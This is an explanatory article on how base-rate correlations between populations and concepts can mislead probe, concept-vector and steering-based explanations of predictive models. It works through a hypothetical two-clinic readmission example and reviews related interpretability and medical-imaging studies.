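# Base-rate correlation as a confound in concept-based explanations of predictive models

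## What the base-rate confound is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a prediction by naming a concept, which is a property of the input that people can recognise, such as "severe illness" in a medical record or "striped" in a photograph. A predictive model is any trained system that maps an input to a probability for each outcome, including a language model that chooses an answer. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a population. Analysts often test a concept-based explanation by changing the concept and checking whether the prediction changes. This test can mislead when the concept is common in a population with an unusually high or low base rate, because the analyst may credit the concept with a result that is due to the population.

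For example, a model might predict whether patients will be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. The patients come from two clinics, H, where 70% are readmitted, and L, where 20% are. Half of all patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Clinic H treats 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. An analyst sees that the model assigns much higher risks to severe patients than to mild ones, and claims that the model uses severity.

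The model may respond only to traces of the clinic in the record, such as the layout of a form. Suppose it assigns a risk of 70% to everyone from H and 20% to everyone from L. Severe patients then receive an average risk of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65%, and mild patients 25%. The gap is 40 percentage points, even though severity has no influence on the model. The model would also look competent, because an analyst who read its output as "readmitted" for H and "not readmitted" for L would find it right in 75% of cases. The analyst could distinguish it from a model that uses severity only by looking at the severe patients at L and the mild patients at H, who make up a tenth of all patients.

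Severity is the causal variable here, meaning that the prediction depends on it according to the explanation. Severe patients are common at the clinic with the high readmission rate, and the resulting statistical link between severity and that clinic's rate is a base-rate correlation.

### Methods for tying a prediction to a concept

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from those activations. If a probe can distinguish patients with severe illness from those with mild illness, the activations contain information correlated with severity.

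A concept vector is a direction in a model's activation space that analysts take to stand for a concept. One way to find it is to subtract the average activations of one group of examples from those of another. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes another kind of concept vector, the concept activation vector. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random examples, then takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs in a class for which a tiny step along that direction raises the model's output for the class. The paper points out that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", in which case the score for stripes includes the effect of redness without showing it. The paper calls such concepts entangled.

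A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. One model predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another predicts the outcome from that list (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020, *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*). For the clinics, the list might contain "severe", "elderly" and "lives alone". A clinician who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and have the second model recompute the risk. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) calls this concept intervention.

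An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a predicted concept or an activation, made to see whether the prediction changes. Steering adds a concept vector to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes a component or a direction from them. If steering along a "severe illness" vector raises the predicted risk, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the vector affects the prediction, but the vector may represent something other than severe illness.

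### From correlation to intervention

A successful probe shows only that a concept can be decoded. In the example, a probe for severity would reach 90% accuracy even if the activations encoded only the clinic.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The paper's example is a language model that refuses some requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, that justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations makes refusals more frequent, that justifies a claim about that replacement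 under the tested conditions, but not the claim that *the* mechanism of refusal has been found.

Chest X-ray research shows why the gap between decoding and use matters. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that a model may encode a patient's race or sex, but that it is unclear how to establish whether the model uses this information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes read a patient's sex from the models' activations with an AUC of 0.942, but removing the part of the activations that sex could linearly predict lowered the AUC for medical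 findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.018, the largest drop of any attribute they tried.

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found a similar gap in text classifiers. Earlier methods often returned concepts that correlated well with the predictions but had almost no impact on them, where impact is the change in the prediction when the concept is removed. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) even documents vectors that line up with a concept but suppress it when added.

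In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built a test with a known answer. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images of single bars in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour. Yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that the correlation between colour and class caused this error. Entanglement would produce the same result, since a direction learned from such bars can encode "vertical" as well as "green". The experiment concerns two correlated concepts, not the base rates of two populations.

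Their proposed measure, the causal concept effect, compares the model's average output under two interventions:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the model, I the image and C the concept. The "do" marks an intervention, which replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value (the standard definition, as given in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025). The formula gives zero for severity in the model that recognises only the clinic, because changing a patient's severity without changing the traces of the clinic doesn't change any prediction, even though the raw averages for severe and mild patients differ by 40 points.

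Few interventions change only severity. An edit may also change the clinic's traces, or it may instead add the same amount to every patient's log-odds of readmission (a prior shift) and so correct some mistaken predictions without any connection to severity.

### A causal graph for the clinics

A confounder is a variable that affects two others, making them correlate even when neither affects the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of hot weather, which increases ice-cream sales and also brings the strong sunlight that burns skin, so ice-cream sales and sunburn rise together. The causal arrows for the clinics are as follows.

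```
population → severity
population → outcome
population → prediction
severity   → outcome
severity   → prediction    (the arrow in dispute)
```

"Population" means the group of people a clinic serves. Suppose H serves a town with more serious illness and little care at home, so its people are sicker and more likely to be readmitted. The population affects the prediction through the traces it leaves in the record, and severity could affect it through test results and diagnoses. No arrow runs from the outcome to the prediction, since the model predicts before the outcome is known. But the model did learn from past outcomes that traces of H go with readmission.

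Severity and the prediction would correlate in this graph even without the disputed arrow, because the population influences both. If an analyst sets severity by hand, the population no longer influences it, so any remaining effect of severity on the prediction must come through the disputed arrow.

The direction of the arrows is an assumption. If doctors sent patients to H because their cases were severe, severity would influence the clinic, and the clinic would be a mediator instead of a confounder. The analyst's claim would then be partly right, because severity would affect predictions through the choice of clinic. Changing severity while holding the clinic fixed would still test whether the model responds to severity itself.

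Bahadori and Heckerman draw a graph in which a hidden variable distorts both the input and the recorded concepts but, unlike the clinic, is independent of the outcome. They replace each concept with its average value given the outcome. Because the hidden variable is independent of the outcome, it contributes only a constant to these averages. In the clinic example, the population affects the outcome, so patients who return come disproportionately from H, and the averages would still reflect the clinic's influence.

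The graph contains causal claims about the world and causal claims about the model, and either kind can be true without the other. The arrow from severity to outcome concerns whether treating a patient's illness would prevent a readmission. Whether the model uses severity is a different matter, represented by the arrow from severity to prediction. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives the old example of European regions where more storks go with higher birth rates. A model's predictions of births could depend on the stork count even though adding storks would not raise the birth rate. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction for lists of important features, since a feature caused by the outcome can be highly predictive without being a cause of it. The analyst's claim that the model uses severity is only about the model, so medical evidence that severity causes readmission does not support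 it. Relying on the clinic would not by itself make the model faulty, and whether a base rate can faithfully explain a prediction is a separate question.

### Three things called a base rate

The clinics illustrate base rate in the sense of **the frequency of an outcome in a population**. The closest real parallel is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), where the labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of chest X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. (Mount Sinai's labelling was also more liberal, so illness does not account for all of that difference.) Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases at both places. A network trained to detect pneumonia on data from both hospitals reached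 an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled patients, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health, because identifying the hospital cannot help rank patients who all come from the same one.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the base rates. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia at 5% overall, and changed only each hospital's share of the cases. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 on patients from a third system in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise on pooled patients is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

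The label frequency of a test set is a property of a collection of examples and may reflect only how someone assembled it. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small language model whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model always answered "entailment", the more common label, so it scored 69.56% while missing all 4,957 contradictions. They use the term "label-outcome confound" for the related problem that success on an item can coincide with giving one particular label.

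Balancing the labels removes the advantage of always guessing the more common outcome, but it doesn't fix the population problem. In the clinic example, 45% of all patients return, so always answering "not readmitted" is right 55% of the time. In a test set with equal numbers of returning and non-returning patients, that accuracy falls to 50%, but a rule that uses only the clinic still scores about 75%.

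**The model's own preference for an answer** before it is given any evidence need not match that answer's frequency in the world or in a test set. For example, a language model given a blank patient record might answer "readmitted" six times in ten. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, study a related quantity, the total probability of all continuations that lead to a given answer. They ask whether directions that are supposed to represent "correct" or "safe" track these totals instead. On two sets of questions about social bias and safety, a fixed steering vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer already had the greater probability, even when that answer was wrong.

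The preference that Yu and colleagues measure corresponds only loosely to a base rate, because they measure it with the question in view, so it may already reflect evidence the model has used. In a cruder form of the problem, a vector pushes every reply toward "yes". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check for this, in which injecting the same concept vectors during unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no" did not increase affirmative replies.

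### The name, and the evidence for it

"Base-rate confound" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Researchers discuss parts of the problem as confounded concepts, entangled concepts, shortcut learning or label bias, but a reader cannot tell from these names which kind of base rate, if any, is involved.

No study found so far demonstrates the whole confound with real populations by showing that a concept explanation passes an intervention test and later proves to depend on a difference in base rates between groups. Most of the evidence concerns label frequencies, the model's answer preferences or correlations between concepts in general. Zech and colleagues use real base rates but do not test a concept explanation. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) intervenes on the activations of a clinical language model to change the race of the patients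 it describes, for illnesses that correlate with race, such as hepatitis B and sarcoidosis. It locates information about race but does not test whether that information explains the apparent effect of some other medical concept.

The closest case is an X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, who removed 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the activations of six models. After each removal, they retrained a classifier and recorded how much worse it predicted each of ten findings. They also measured how strongly each attribute was associated with each finding among patients at the one hospital that supplied the images. The strength of that association explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops, while how well the activations encoded the attribute added very little. An ablation that seems to reveal what a model relies on may therefore largely reflect which conditions occur together in the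 local patients. Kim and colleagues describe the result as associational, not causal. The clinic example shows why this caution is warranted. Heart failure visibly changes a chest X-ray, so removing it from the activations may remove real signs of disease along with information about the patient's group, and the drop in AUC does not separate the two.

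## How an intervention on the wrong variable can look effective

Suppose the analyst builds a "severe illness" vector by subtracting the average activations for mild patients from those for severe patients. Because most severe patients come from clinic H and most mild ones from clinic L, the vector may also encode the difference between the clinics. Steering with it could make the model treat every patient as if they came from clinic H, where readmission is common. Accuracy would then rise on some test sets even if the vector carried no information about illness.

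### The arithmetic of a prior shift

The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale Bayes' theorem is a sum:

log-odds of readmission given the record = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds depend only on the base rate. The likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence in the record, is how many times as common such a record is among patients who return as among those who don't. If 20% of patients return, the prior odds are 0.25. A record six times as common among returning patients raises the odds to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a risk of 60%.

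If the model assumes a base rate of 70% instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio stays the same and the log prior odds rise by

log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.2/0.8) = 0.847 + 1.386 ≈ 2.23

So every patient's log-odds rise by 2.23, whatever the record contains. This multiplies the odds by about 9.3.

The same adjustment is good practice when someone moves a classifier to a population with a different, known base rate, and *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the formula for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that the adjustment doesn't change the size of an error in the classifier's score when measured in log-odds, though it may change the size when measured as a probability.

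Language models do not adjust exactly for a stated base rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their assistant-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of AI authorship for every text. The base models shifted by less than this, and most of the assistant versions shifted by more. Because the models got the base rate from a sentence in the prompt, we cannot infer from this result how large a shift a steering vector would cause.

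### Accuracy at the two clinics

The model in the previous section detected only the clinic. An example with a different model shows how a prior shift affects accuracy. This model uses some medical evidence to sort records into three kinds, and it applies a base rate of 20% to all of them. It predicts readmission when the estimated risk is above 50%.

| Evidence in the record | Share of returning patients | Share of other patients | Likelihood ratio | Risk before the shift | Risk after the shift |
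|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 93% |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 16% | 64% |
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 5% | 32% |

Before the intervention, the model predicts readmission only for patients with strong evidence. It correctly identifies 60% of the patients who are readmitted and 90% of those who are not. After the intervention, it also predicts readmission for patients with ambiguous records, so it correctly identifies 90% of the patients who are readmitted and 50% of those who are not.

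| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at H, where 70% return | 69% | 78% |
| Accuracy at L, where 20% return | 84% | 58% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 70% |

At H, for example, accuracy before the intervention is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%. Balanced accuracy averages the two rates without weighting them by how common each outcome is.

The intervention changes predictions only for patients with ambiguous records. At H, 21% of all patients have an ambiguous record and return, and 12% have one and don't return, so the intervention gains 9 points. At L, the figures are 6% and 32%, so it loses 26 points. In general, if a share p of patients return, the intervention gains 0.30p and loses 0.40(1 − p). These are equal at p = 4/7, so there is a net gain only when more than about 57% of patients return.

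The analyst, who is testing a vector for severe illness, may well test it on severe patients. If, for simplicity, the chance of returning depends only on the clinic, 65% of severe patients and 25% of mild patients return. Accuracy then rises from 70.5% to 76% among severe patients and falls from 82.5% to 60% among mild ones. The table has no column for severity, so the base-rate correlation produces this whole pattern, even though the vector appears to help the model with severe illness in particular.

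The model's risks were too low at H, and the shift makes them exactly right there and too high at L. The improvement at H is real, but it does not follow that it happened because the model took better account of severity.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the model has the same sensitivity (the share of readmissions it catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it clears) at both clinics. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows how both can change with the population, although *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* treats them as constants for a given test and disease. If a disease is rarer because people's underlying measurements are lower on average, and the cut-off stays the same, sensitivity falls and specificity rises. In the paper's example, both varied by 30%.

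H's patients are sicker, so the model might catch 70% of readmissions there and clear 80% of the other patients before the intervention, then catch 95% and clear 40% afterwards. Accuracy at H would rise from 73% to 78.5%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 9. The analyst therefore has to measure both rates at each clinic.

### Why the ranking of patients stays the same

Adding 2.23 to every patient's log-odds cannot change their order, so the AUC, which depends only on that order, stays at 0.805 in the example (counting a tie as half). The shift has the same effect on predictions as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 9.7%.

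Medical researchers use this fact when they adapt a risk model to a new hospital. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, re-estimating only the model's constant term cut the average error in log-odds from 1.805 to −0.045 without changing how well the model ranked patients.

If the shift differs between clinics, the pooled AUC can change. Suppose the vector adds 2.23 for patients at H and nothing for patients at L. Patients at H now rank above patients at L with similar records. Because patients at H do return more often, the pooled AUC rises from 0.805 to 0.879, while the AUC within each clinic stays at 0.805. The pneumonia network trained on two hospitals showed the same pattern. To rule out a base-rate effect, an analyst needs the AUC within each population.

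The rule also applies only when there are two outcomes. Suppose a model gives one patient probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for outcomes A, B and C, and another patient 45%, 10% and 45%. The first patient ranks higher for A. Tripling the weight of B for both patients and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one reverses that order, because the first patient's probability of A falls to 28% and the second's to 37.5%. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, re-estimating only the constant terms of a model with three outcomes changed its ranking scores too little to show at two decimals. Still, a small change in AUC does not rule out a shift in a language model's preferences among several answers.

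### Gains from lowering the bar for an answer

Experiments have shown similar gains, although the shift in these cases is in how readily a model gives an answer, not in the base rates of two populations. Yuan and Vlachos expect steering vectors to pick up a bias toward one answer whenever a model's failures fall mostly on one label.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines methods meant to stop image-reading models from reporting objects that aren't there. One of them, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the image and on a distorted copy, then subtracts whatever the distorted copy makes likely. The distortion was supposed to bring out hallucinated objects, but it mostly made the model answer "No", so subtracting its influence pushed the model towards "Yes".

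On a set of yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs, where the model had answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time, the method raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model had already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time, it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions in the benchmark, so on the first set the method found about 85% of the objects present, up from 76%, but also reported about 8% of the absent objects, up from 2%.

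Yin and colleagues then tried a rule unrelated to hallucination, which switched the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of the two answers were close. It reached 89.6% accuracy on the first set, which is strong evidence that a model can score higher there without reading the image any better. Because the labels were balanced, balanced accuracy equaled accuracy and would not have revealed the problem. Balanced accuracy fell in the clinic example only because the cut-off moved too far. If a model initially gives one answer very rarely, a uniform shift toward that answer can raise balanced accuracy too.

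*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tests steering on a model that grades photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings Green, Yellow or Red, where Red means unsafe. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were Red, but the unsteered model identified only 10 of them and marked no others Red. Zhou derived a "fear" direction from emotional photographs that showed no structural damage and added it to the model's activations. The model then identified 76% of the Red buildings, up from 27%, and its macro-F1, a score averaged over the three grades, rose by 0.174. Adding a random vector of the same length raised the share identified by only 5 percentage points.

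These numbers alone are not enough to conclude that the fear direction helps the model recognise dangerous damage, because the steered model also marked 10 of the 28 other buildings as Red, where before it had marked none. Zhou attributes the gain in macro-F1 partly to the label frequencies of the test set, in which Red is the majority. Only one of 24 comparisons of macro-F1 remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The comparison with a random vector shows that the effect is specific to the fear direction, but not whether the model recognises damage better or just marks buildings as Red more readily.

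To separate the two, Zhou used signal detection theory, which describes a judge by two numbers. Let H be the share of Red buildings marked Red, F the share of other buildings marked Red, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the judge tells the classes apart, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence it takes for the judge to answer "Red". Steering lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

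The fall in d′ may not mean that recognition got worse. The formula gives the same d′ at every cut-off only if the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. In the clinic example, d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.28 after the shift, though the ranking of patients is identical. Zhou's starting value also relies on a correction for having no false alarms. It is safer to conclude that the steering moved the criterion a long way and did not demonstrably improve recognition.

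Steering along the fear direction also did more than shift the prior, which would have changed the output probabilities uniformly. When Zhou instead lowered the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until it marked as many buildings Red as the steered model had, macro-F1 was 0.376, compared with 0.556 with steering.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models recognise when an action is called for. They reported that such a push raised accuracy for models that had been too reluctant to act and lowered it for models that had been too ready. The pattern did not always hold. Of three initially reluctant models they steered on a benchmark about when to call a software tool, one lost 3.2 points and the other two gained half a point or less.

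### When the average hides a reversal

In a prior shift every case moves in the same direction by the same amount. An average can mislead in a different way when the cases don't move together. Suppose 60% of the patients in a test come from H and steering raises their log-odds by 1.5, while the other 40% come from L and their log-odds fall by 0.5. The mean change is

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = +0.7

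The analyst reports that the severity vector raises predicted risk. For two patients in five it lowers it, and no patient moves by 0.7.

A larger sample does not help. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.98, so with 400 patients the mean would be about fourteen standard errors above zero. The sign of the mean depends on the mix of patients. If a share q of them comes from H, the mean is 2q − 0.5, which is negative when q is below a quarter. Two analysts with the same model and vector could reach opposite conclusions because one had more patients from L.

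Daniel Tan describes this problem in an informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*. Researchers commonly intervene on a model, for example by ablating one component, and compare the average of some measure before and after. Tan points out that they could combine a dataset on which the intervention works with one on which it does nothing and still find an average effect. If the measure rises by 2 on half the examples and doesn't change on the rest, the average rise is 1, so the hypothesis being tested appears to hold for the whole dataset when it holds for only half.

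Tan had encountered the illusion twice. One case came from work with Jacob Drori on the indirect-object task, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this order of names ABBA, and they call it BABA if the sentence begins "When John and Mary". Tan and Drori were studying a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the use of sparse autoencoders relies on the hypothesis that activations can be broken down into meaningful features in this way.

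Causal analysis over all the sentences supported the feature's involvement in the task. Tan then looked at where the feature was active and found that it was involved only in the BABA sentences. The feature could still cause the model's answers to those sentences, but it would be a mistake to claim that it explains the whole task.

In the other case, Tan tested a steering vector on questions about gun rights. The average effect rose smoothly as Tan increased the steering strength, but a sizeable fraction of examples moved the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines what predicts such failures. Neither case involves base rates. In the first, sentence patterns play the role of the clinics. In the second, Tan does not identify what distinguishes the examples that reversed.

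One reader replied that any method that summarises a model's behaviour over a chosen dataset has this weakness, and that researchers had already documented it for several standard measures of feature importance. For example, *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) examines a common plot of how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. It replaces the average curve with a separate curve for each case, so that a reader can see when some rise and others fall. But *RHALE* (2023) warns that when features are correlated, the individual curves share a limitation of the average curve. Changing severity alone in a record from H, for instance, may produce a combination of features that hardly any real patient has.

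Another reader asked whether the feature's causal role was therefore spurious, and whether a good measure should require an effect on individual examples as well as on average. Tan guessed that spurious factors had not unduly influenced the result, but had not tested this rigorously. Tan recommended that researchers report the variance of an effect alongside its mean and, if they suspect in advance that a factor such as the sentence pattern is responsible, measure how much of the variance it explains.

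Choosing how to divide the data in advance matters because an analyst who tries enough divisions will eventually find one that seems to explain the variation. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level is 64%. Tan made the same objection to removing examples until the variance is small. An analyst who notices a reversal only after looking at the results can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new patients.

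### What to report

Variance alone would not expose both errors. The changes in log-odds vary widely in the mixed population but don't vary at all in a pure prior shift, so even a very consistent effect may be an error. If the analyst measured only probabilities, a uniform shift could also look like a difference between kinds of patient, because the log-odds shift of 2.23 raises a risk of 5% by 27 points and a risk of 16% by 48 points.

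| Quantity | Error it can expose | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readmissions caught and share of other patients cleared | Prior shift | 60% to 90%, and 90% to 50% |
| Accuracy at each clinic, with the outcome rate at which the gain vanishes | Prior shift | +9 points at H, −26 at L; 57% |
| AUC within each clinic | Prior shift | 0.805 before and after |
| Mean change in log-odds, separately for patients who returned and patients who didn't | Prior shift | +2.23 for both |
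| Standard deviation of the changes, and share of patients who moved against the mean | Mixed population | 0.98, and 40% |
| Mean change in each group chosen in advance, with the number of groups examined | Mixed population | +1.5 at H, −0.5 at L; two groups |

Equal changes of +2.23 among patients who returned and patients who didn't would not prove that the vector is unrelated to severity. If a model adds up its evidence, steering every patient along a true severity direction would also raise everyone's log-odds by the same amount. A vector that encodes only the clinic would give identical results, so the analyst would have to look at the examples used to build the vector to tell the two apart.

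## Checking the data behind a probe or concept vector

The analyst can work out how much of the difference between the clinics ends up in the "severe illness" vector, because that amount depends only on which clinics treated the severe and mild patients.

### How the clinic enters the vector

Let Z be 1 for a severe patient and 0 for a mild one, and let B be 1 for a patient at clinic H and 0 for a patient at L. Suppose the activations at some layer are

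a = u_Z·Z + u_B·B + noise

where u_Z is what severity adds to the activations, u_B is what coming from H adds, and the noise averages zero in every group. H treats 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, so the averages are

```
severe patients:  u_Z + 0.9·u_B
mild patients:          0.1·u_B
difference:       u_Z + 0.8·u_B
```

The 0.8 is a bias, not a sampling error, so collecting more records from the same clinics won't change it. If the model doesn't represent severity, u_Z is zero and the "severe illness" vector is just the clinic direction, slightly shortened.

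In the model that detects only the clinic, the predicted risks at H and L differ by 2.23 in log-odds. If the log-odds are a linear function of these activations, adding the vector raises every patient's log-odds by 0.8 × 2.23 = 1.79. Predicted risk rises from 20% to 60% for a patient at L and from 70% to 93% for a patient at H. The analyst sees a large, consistent response to "severity" even though the model has no information about severity.

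Balancing the classes does not help. In general the coefficient on u_B is

P(B = 1 | Z = 1) − P(B = 1 | Z = 0)

which does not involve the share of patients who are severe. Half the patients in the example are severe already. If severe illness were rare, and the analyst drew equal numbers of severe and mild records, 90% of the severe records would still come from H and 10% of the mild ones, so the coefficient would still be 0.8.

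### Why a trained probe also leans on the clinic

Even when the activations contain severity itself, a logistic probe will also use information about the clinic unless it can decode severity without error, because its weights are fitted to predict severity as well as possible.

Suppose u_Z and u_B have length 1 and are at right angles. The probe can read the clinic exactly, but its reading of severity, x, is Z plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Of the patients at H, 90% are severe, and of those at L, 10%. Bayes' theorem then gives the log-odds that a patient is severe as

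```
at H:  (x − 0.5)/σ² + log 9
at L:  (x − 0.5)/σ² − log 9
```

This is a linear function of x and the clinic, so a logistic probe with enough data will learn it. The weight on severity is 1/σ², which shrinks as the reading gets noisier, while the weight on the clinic stays at 2 × log 9 = 4.39.

| Noise in the severity reading (σ) | Weight on severity | Weight on clinic | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, severe at L and mild at H | AUC within one clinic |
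|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 4.39 | 98.8% | 93% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.39 | 93.0% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.39 | 90.1% | 4% | 0.76 |
| No severity information | 0 | 4.39 | 90% | 0% | 0.50 |

The probe in the second row is wrong about more than half of the patients whose severity is unusual for their clinic, even though it beats the 90% accuracy that the clinic alone would give and ranks patients well within each clinic. A probe that used only x would be right about 84% of patients in every group. Using the clinic as well therefore raises overall accuracy by nine points but lowers accuracy on the unusual patients by 38 points.

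A logistic probe is less clean than a difference of averages when severity is hard to read. The probe's weight on the clinic is 4.39σ² times its weight on severity, where σ is the noise in the severity signal. The same ratio is 0.8 for the difference of averages, so the probe is the worse choice when σ is above about 0.43.

In image models, a balanced probe can detect an object fairly well from correlates alone. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a standard image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images without the object that the probe had classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to pick out those mistakes, so it never saw a labelled example of the object. It still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared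 with 81% for the ordinary probes. The vectors from the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" vectors.

A probe for "car", for example, responded to roads and vegetation. Some of the misclassified images may have contained things that resemble the object, so the surroundings may not account for all of the 74%. The result concerns correlations between concepts in photographs, not the base rates of populations. But the classes were exactly balanced throughout, and vectors made by subtracting averages were very similar to those from trained probes.

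### Checking the examples

The cheapest check is a table of the concept against the population. For 1,000 patients it would be

| | Clinic H | Clinic L |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 50 |
| Mild | 50 | 450 |
| Readmitted | 70% | 20% |

The correlation between severity and clinic is 0.8, and only 100 patients help separate the two. This correlation contaminates the vector whatever the outcome rates in the bottom row are, but it creates a base-rate confound only if those rates differ. The table can't be used to find a population that nobody recorded, or to establish that the activations contain any trace of the clinic. Training a probe to predict the clinic would show whether they do.

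When there are several population variables, such as the ward, the year and the version of the form, a single table can't show how well they predict severity together. The analyst can instead train a classifier to predict severity from those variables, without the model's activations. Here that classifier would be 90% accurate, so a probe's 90.1% accuracy would be a negligible improvement.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses the same control when testing whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates seen from unseen questions may respond to any difference between the two sets, including topic and style if one set is more recent. Braun therefore compares the probe with the strongest classifier an analyst can build from the surface differences between the sets.

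Subtracting such a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is also an estimate. In Braun's tests on a family of small language models, one result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the baseline as fixed, and 0.0745 when he allowed for its uncertainty. With 1,000 test patients, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one point, so scoring a point or two above the clinic-only classifier is little evidence that a probe is better.

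This comparison can also understate how much a probe has learned about severity. The probe with σ = 1 barely beats the clinic-only classifier, but its AUC of 0.76 within each clinic shows that it contains information about severity. A probe that clearly beats the clinic-only classifier, like the one with σ = 0.5, may still get most of its accuracy from information about the clinic.

### Matching and reweighting

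The contamination disappears if severe and mild patients come from the two clinics in the same proportions. Matching discards patients until the proportions agree. From the 1,000 patients above, the analyst would keep 50 from each of the four groups and discard the other 800.

Reweighting keeps every patient but counts the unusual ones more heavily. Each patient gets the weight P(B)/P(B | Z), which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a severe patient at H or a mild one at L, and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the others. In the weighted data, each severity group is split evenly between the clinics, so the difference between the weighted averages is u_Z. Because 100 patients carry half the total weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted patients, which is more than the 200 that matching leaves but far fewer than 1,000. Either method makes severe illness equally common at the two clinics,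 so a logistic probe's weight on the clinic falls from 4.39 to zero.

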